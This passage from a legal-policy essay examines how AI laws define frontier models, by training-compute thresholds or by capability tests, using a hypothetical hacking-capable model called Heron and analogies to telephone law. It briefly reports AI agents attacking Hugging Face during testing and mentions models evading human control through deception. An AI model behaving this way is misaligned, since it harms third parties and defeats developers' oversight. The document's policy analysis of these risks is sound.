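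A crude compute threshold does little harm if the duties it triggers are light. A company whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to publish a report that it can write in a few weeks. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and a single threshold can't catch more dangerous models without also catching more harmless ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that American bills have often set the training threshold high, and that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that supply computing power. Those suppliers could have helped verify developers' compute totals, because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long.

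### Changing the number

An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. An amendment replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly. Only the legislature can now change the definitions.

The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute is a good measure by the first two criteria but, judging by the Claude estimates, a poor one by the third.

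A yearly report may also be too slow. If the legislature acted on the first report during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. With sixfold gains, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when the department reported would take about 1.7 × 10^25 by then.

A legislature could instead write into the law a schedule that divides the threshold by six every year. That would keep the covered level of ability roughly constant, but after three years the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^23 operations. At the prices in the earlier example, a training run of that size costs about $640,000, so the threshold would no longer exclude universities and small firms. The $500 million tier would protect them from the heaviest duties, but not from transparency reports. A schedule would also write today's estimate of efficiency into the statute, and that estimate could become outdated as quickly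 as the threshold.

New York has more room to act without its legislature because the amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An agency normally can't replace a number that the legislature has enacted, but it could explain how to count synthetic data, abandoned steps or another firm's base model. Such rules would settle many close cases before anyone had to sue, but the law would still leave out efficient models that fall below the threshold.

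Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. More efficient training lowers the loss, so this measure would reflect improvements that a count of operations doesn't. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned of drawbacks, including that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all.

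That omission can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. A limit on loss would have treated the three models alike. SB 53's count of operations does include reinforcement learning, but it doesn't measure how much ability the extra operations added.

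*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The threshold may soon matter less, because standards that apply to every company don't need one. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state report also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. To use that power, the state would need to define what the model is doing, which it could not do by counting the operations used to train it.

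## Frontier AI laws that refer to capabilities

Legislators count training operations because they expect models trained with more operations to be more capable. A law can also describe capabilities directly, and lawmakers have tried several ways of doing so. The choice of verb affects the result as much as it did for voice recordings under BIPA.

### The wordings

The 2023 executive order covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the order's three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses, and evading human control through deception. The model also needed at least tens of billions of parameters, so a small model excellent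 at hacking would have fallen outside the definition.

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also had a capability test, which covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The drafters wanted the law to keep up with more efficient training. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, about 2.8 × 10^24 operations would have been enough to meet the test by 2026. The final bill dropped this test, which would have brought more models under the law over time, and added the $100 million cost requirement, which could only exclude models.

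The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this standard is relative, a model can stop meeting it without changing, once better models appear. When the Commission itself designates a model, it considers seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations also mentions the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

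The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois use training compute to determine which models they cover. Capabilities matter mainly in the definition of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado summarizes the standard in the frontier laws as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

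California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore involves a capability test, but each developer writes its own.

### One model under each wording

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations and 200 billion parameters. An evaluator gives it 20 simulated company networks and counts breaking into ten or more as a pass. Heron, as released, breaks into four. With a vulnerability scanner and a place to run its own code, it breaks into 11. An engineer then spends a week and $5,000 fine-tuning it on solved hacking exercises, and it breaks into 18.

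The four tests drawn from the voice cases ran from data that a company has used to identify someone to data that it could learn to convert. Heron's results fit on much the same scale:

| Wording | Closest test from the voice cases | Is Heron covered? |
|---|---|---|
| "is used to" break into networks | Used to identify | Only once somebody uses it for an attack |
| "exhibits" the ability | Able to identify as stored | No, if the evaluator must test it as released |
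| "can" break into networks | Able after a step the company has | Yes, if its tools count |
| "could be easily modified to" | Able after a step the company could build, if the step is easy | Yes, if a week's work is easy |
| "could be modified to" | Able after any step the company could build | Yes, along with many other large models |

The word "exhibits" is ambiguous. Heron has also exhibited the ability to break into 11 networks when the evaluator supplied the tools. A developer would want the court to consider the product that customers receive, while an attorney general would want the court to consider the best result anyone has seen.

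The pass mark also matters. An attacker who can try many targets doesn't need to succeed half the time. If Heron as released has a 20% chance against each network, and the attempts are independent, its chance of breaking into at least one network out of ten is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or 89%, although it failed the test. The executive order required "high levels of performance", and a court would have had to decide whether a 20% success rate can be high when the task is a crime.

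The laws and proposals would treat Heron differently, partly for reasons unrelated to hacking. The executive order would probably have covered it because of the fine-tuning result. On the sixfold estimate, SB 1047's May 2024 text would have covered it regardless of how it performed on the networks, because Heron's training compute was well above 2.8 × 10^24 operations. In the EU, Heron's compute is above the level at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities. Its developer could argue that Heron is far behind the most advanced models, and a hacking score would be only part of the evidence. The three state laws would not cover Heron even if it broke into all 20 networks, because its training took less than a third of the compute they require.

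If training Heron had taken 2 × 10^26 operations instead, its developer would have to consider the Californian definition of catastrophic risk. That definition covers risks from storing a model as well as from using or deploying it, so the developer could hardly ignore what a thief might do with a stolen copy after a week of fine-tuning. But the item on cyberattacks requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover an attack in which a criminal directs Heron step by step, even if the attack would have been impossible without the model.

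### "Capacity" in telephone law

American courts have already considered whether a machine counts as having an ability that it would gain only after being modified. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones from an automatic dialling system, which it defines as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. An illegal call can cost the caller $500, or three times that if the violation was wilful.

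In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that equipment's "capacity" included functions it could gain through later changes, such as new software. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this reading in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), because an ordinary smartphone could become an automatic dialler if its owner downloaded an app. Under the FCC's reading, someone might break federal law by texting a party invitation to a new acquaintance whose number came from a mutual friend.

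The court didn't limit "capacity" to what a device can do at this moment, since even a purpose-built dialler does nothing until someone switches it on. It thought the labels "present" and "potential" mattered less than how much work it would take to enable a function, which could range from flipping a switch to completely rebuilding the equipment.

*Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) narrowed the law in another way. Noah Duguid had received texts about attempts to log in to a Facebook account he did not have. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the equipment must have the capacity to use a random or sequential number generator, and that a system that texts stored numbers without one does not qualify. The ruling made disputes about capacity less important, because fewer machines come close to having the required function, but it did not settle how much modification a court may assume.

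The word "easily" in the executive order limits how much change to a model can be assumed, as the *ACA* court thought necessary. Fine-tuning Heron takes more than flipping a switch, but its original training cost more than 8,000 times as much, about $42 million at the chip prices used for SB 1047's cost test. A court would probably consider the fine-tuning easy for a company with engineers, but might not for a member of the public.

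The executive order did not specify for whom the modification had to be easy. If Heron's developer publishes its parameters, anyone with some skill and $5,000 can fine-tune it. If the developer keeps them secret, outsiders can fine-tune the model only through whatever service the developer offers. The developer can refuse, so modifying the model may be almost impossible for them. *Zellmer* similarly did not specify who must be able to identify a face.

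The comparison with phones is limited because a definition that covered too many AI models would burden far fewer people. The FCC's reading was absurd largely because most American adults own a smartphone.

### The model or the model with its tools

The Ninth Circuit examined Facebook's face signatures separately from the rest of the feature that used them. Heron's result with tools raises the same problem of separating a component from the system that uses it, because the 11 break-ins depended on a scanner and a computer that are not part of the network.

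Sun and colleagues define a model by its trained parameters. Their definition includes the main parameters and any adapter, a small set of extra parameters that some kinds of fine-tuning attach to an unchanged base model. It excludes the instructions a company gives the model before each conversation and any database the model consults.

On this approach, the score of 11 belongs to a system that contains Heron, and the score of 18 arguably belongs to a different model, since fine-tuning has changed or added parameters. A law that covered only what "the model exhibits" might then miss both results. Adding "could be easily modified to exhibit" would cover the fine-tuned version, but it would cover the version with a scanner only if giving a model a tool counts as modifying it.

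It is harder to decide whether safeguards count as part of a model. Sun and colleagues answer "maybe" for filters that block dangerous requests or outputs, because some filters are lists of rules and others are trained networks. A developer could replace a list of forbidden words with a small trained network that does the same job, and argue that the safeguard had become part of the model. The executive order avoided this argument by covering models regardless of any safeguards their developers had added for users. That makes sense if people can remove the safeguards, or if the developer itself works without them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company "deliberately omits or removes" protections while it experiments with and trains its models. If so,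 testing the public version would reveal little about the version that could escape during an experiment.

There are also good reasons to consider the whole system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that the parts they had added had drawn out the behaviour. SB 53 similarly excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. For Heron, a court could compare the scanner's results with and without the model. If the scanner breaks into one network alone and 11 with the model, the model contributed a great deal, regardless of who owns the scanner.

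### Who runs the test and who has the results

Under the state laws, developers mostly test their own models. A large developer in California measures a model against its own thresholds, then publishes a summary and discloses how much it involved outside evaluators. The European Commission can reach its own conclusion, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, but it will often depend on the developer for access.

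Even an invited evaluator may be unable to publish everything it finds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives an unusually open account of such an arrangement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. It also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

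An attorney general can demand more information from an AI company than an evaluator can, but may not get it quickly. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that a state trying to prove a capability might spend its first year arguing about documents, as Natalie Delgado had to do with Meta. After filing suit, the state could ask a judge to make the company hand over its test results, under an order that keeps sensitive parts confidential.

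A developer can also affect the evidence by choosing which tests to run. If a company never fine-tunes Heron on hacking exercises, it will have no record of the 18 break-ins. A law that covers a model only when its developer knows of a dangerous ability would reward the company for not testing. SB 53's word "foreseeable" is better because it can cover dangers that a company should have foreseen but didn't.

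### When experts disagree

A legislature could define an advanced model as one that can complete half of a set of software tasks that each take a skilled person ten hours. This threshold is a "time horizon", the measure METR uses. It is much harder to prove that a model meets this threshold than one based on a number of operations, although the two seem about equally exact.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that its task collection contained few very long tasks, that some of the human completion times were guesses, and that the best models already solved nearly all the tasks. In litigation, the state's expert would emphasise the 12-hour estimate, while the developer's expert would emphasise the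 lower bound of 5.3 hours.

The state could still win despite the width of that interval. In a civil case, the state usually has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, a much lower standard than scientists normally apply. If 12 hours is the best estimate and an error is about as likely in either direction, a judge could reasonably find that the model is above the ten-hour threshold. The same estimate would be a poor basis for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

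Some disagreements come from choices of method, so more testing would not resolve them. METR calculates how long a task takes people using only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A model's measured horizon of eight hours would then become 10.2 to 11.8 hours. The model would cross the legal line without being retested, because an expert had counted people's failures differently. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could raise or lower the result by a factor of 2.3.

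The rate of progress was much more stable in the same analysis, changing by less than 10% under every method. Time horizons are therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than that a particular model exceeds a threshold. A legal definition usually needs evidence about the threshold.

Experts may also disagree about which tasks count. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks exaggerate, but the benchmarks and the company data may measure different things. Office work often involves vague instructions and missing information. Breaking into a network is closer to a benchmark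 task, because the attacker can easily tell whether it worked.

Harder tests help measure AI capabilities, up to a point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added some tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and others that need more judgment. One of these asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Such a task has no automatic score, so the evidence is the graders' opinion.

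The items in California's definition of catastrophic risk also differ in how directly evaluators can test them. An evaluator can build a network and see whether a model breaks into it, but can't responsibly test "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon by letting a model help make one. Evaluators have to use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory work, and an opposing expert can always argue that the substitute was too easy or too different from the real task.

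A court has several ways to deal with such a dispute. The judge can exclude an expert whose method is too unreliable. Illinois and New York courts generally admit evidence from a new scientific method only if specialists in the field accept it, which may be an obstacle for a recently invented test. The judge can also appoint a neutral expert, though judges seldom do. Otherwise the judge or jury deciding the facts chooses between the experts. In the case over Facebook's Tag Suggestions, the parties agreed about the source code but still needed a jury to decide what it did. In a dispute over an AI model's capabilities, the parties may also disagree about the test.

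### The case for and against capability definitions

The best argument for defining models by capability is that compute is only a proxy. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions based on proxies can drift from their purpose. Anthropic's disclosure about Claude showed how soon this drift can happen. A capability definition would cover Heron because of the break-ins and exclude a model trained with ten times as much compute that could only translate poetry.

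The most practical objection to defining covered models by capability is that a developer can't test a model before training it. The executive order applied some duties to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. Under its capability definition, those companies would have had to predict what the model would be able to do. SB 1047 handled this better with the phrase "could reasonably be expected", because a developer can make a reasonable forecast from its planned compute. But the forecast concerned general performance, and a developer may foresee that a model will be better overall without foreseeing that it will be good at hacking.

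Wang and Barocas (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that general-purpose models are harder to evaluate than predictive systems. If a system predicts whether borrowers will repay, an evaluator can compare its predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its benchmark results may reveal little about how it performs after someone adapts it. Heron's scores of 4, 11 and 18 are an example. Wang and Barocas recommend regulating what people do with AI and the effects it has, and using technical proxies sparingly.

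Regulating how AI is used works well for lending or hiring, where existing law already covers the activity. It works less well when the harm comes before anyone has used the model in a regulated way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a law on how customers use a product would not have applied. A use-based law also comes too late for a model whose parameters anyone can download, since the developer can't take them back.

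### Regulating verbs instead of nouns

In the law review article *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley took the case against definitions further, arguing that no good definition of robots or AI exists, even among experts, and that one may never exist, because the technologies vary so much and change so quickly. Even a careful definition can cover things its drafters never considered. Their examples include a California law on social media bots, which they thought broad enough to treat some people with smartphones as bots, and federal vehicle standards that assumed a human driver.

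"You Might Be a Robot" (Casey and Lemley, 2020) mainly recommends regulating behaviour, or "verbs, not nouns". If a law has to distinguish robots from people or other machines, the paper favours having courts decide case by case, using functional criteria. If a written definition is unavoidable, it argues that the definition should be temporary and that regulators should write it instead of legislators.

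The Samsung ruling on BIPA partly supports them, because the verb "collect" helped decide the case without any finding about face geometry. But the court had to interpret that verb too.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is closer to what Casey and Lemley recommended. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The opening pages describe models with "advanced cyber capabilities" that can find new weaknesses and attack on their own, but give no figure for training compute. In those pages, the state objects to OpenAI's conduct, such as testing dangerous models without enough supervision and misleading the public about it. Those claims would not depend on whether the experimental models took more than 10^26 operations to train. However, the unfair competition law also covers practices that break other laws, so the caption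 does not rule out a claim based on SB 53.

Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs describe frontier systems as "those at the leading edge of AI capability". That description is clear enough for an accusation but would be much too vague for a court order, because a company that must stop or change its work on frontier systems has to know which systems those are. So even a lawsuit about conduct may need a definition when the judge decides on a remedy.

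A law based only on conduct also can't easily require anyone to prepare for an accident, because a legislature that wants safety plans in advance has to specify who must write them and for which models. Casey and Lemley's advice is more useful for prohibitions and lawsuits than for the reporting duties that make up most of the frontier laws.

### Letting an agency write the test

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, consult companies about it and update it regularly. The definition would replace the compute threshold of 10^26 operations that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, borrows from the states. The proposal resembles Casey and Lemley's second-best option.

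*Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports that federal rulemaking takes from six months to more than four years, with an average of about 18 months at the Department of Transportation. METR's original plot showed AI time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, they would become about 23 times as long in 18 months.

How much this matters depends on the kind of definition. The EU's standard is relative to the most advanced models, so somebody has to keep checking which models those are. A rule about models that can break into a well-defended network could stay the same for years, because the danger doesn't decrease when other models improve, though the agency would still have to update the test as network defences changed.

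Congress can also let an agency act faster. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe an agency that issued weekly rules on how much of certain farm products growers could sell, without the usual period for public comment, because it couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI agency could argue that new models are just as unpredictable, though each farm limit lasted only a week, and an AI rule might stay in force longer.

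Courts may be less willing to accept an agency's definition than they once were. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the rule that federal judges must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". The Department of Energy had defined it to include motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court upheld the department's definition in 2011 because it was reasonable. Today a judge might instead decide which side had read the statute better. Congress can avoid most of this risk by expressly authorizing the agency to define the term. However, the power to change the number of operations in a definition might not allow the agency to replace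 that number with a test of hacking ability.

An agency could save time by adopting a test that someone else maintains. But Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a federal regulation must name a particular version of an outside standard, so the regulation doesn't change when the standard does. A statute can incorporate future versions, as the federal definition of "drug" does with an official list of medicines.

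A law that refers to an outside test of AI capabilities can fix one version or adopt updates automatically, and both options have drawbacks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks were better but acknowledged that they slightly changed what it was measuring. A regulation tied to the old set would have kept a test that the best models were about to outgrow. A statute that automatically adopted the new set would have let a private non-profit change which companies the law covered by choosing different tasks.
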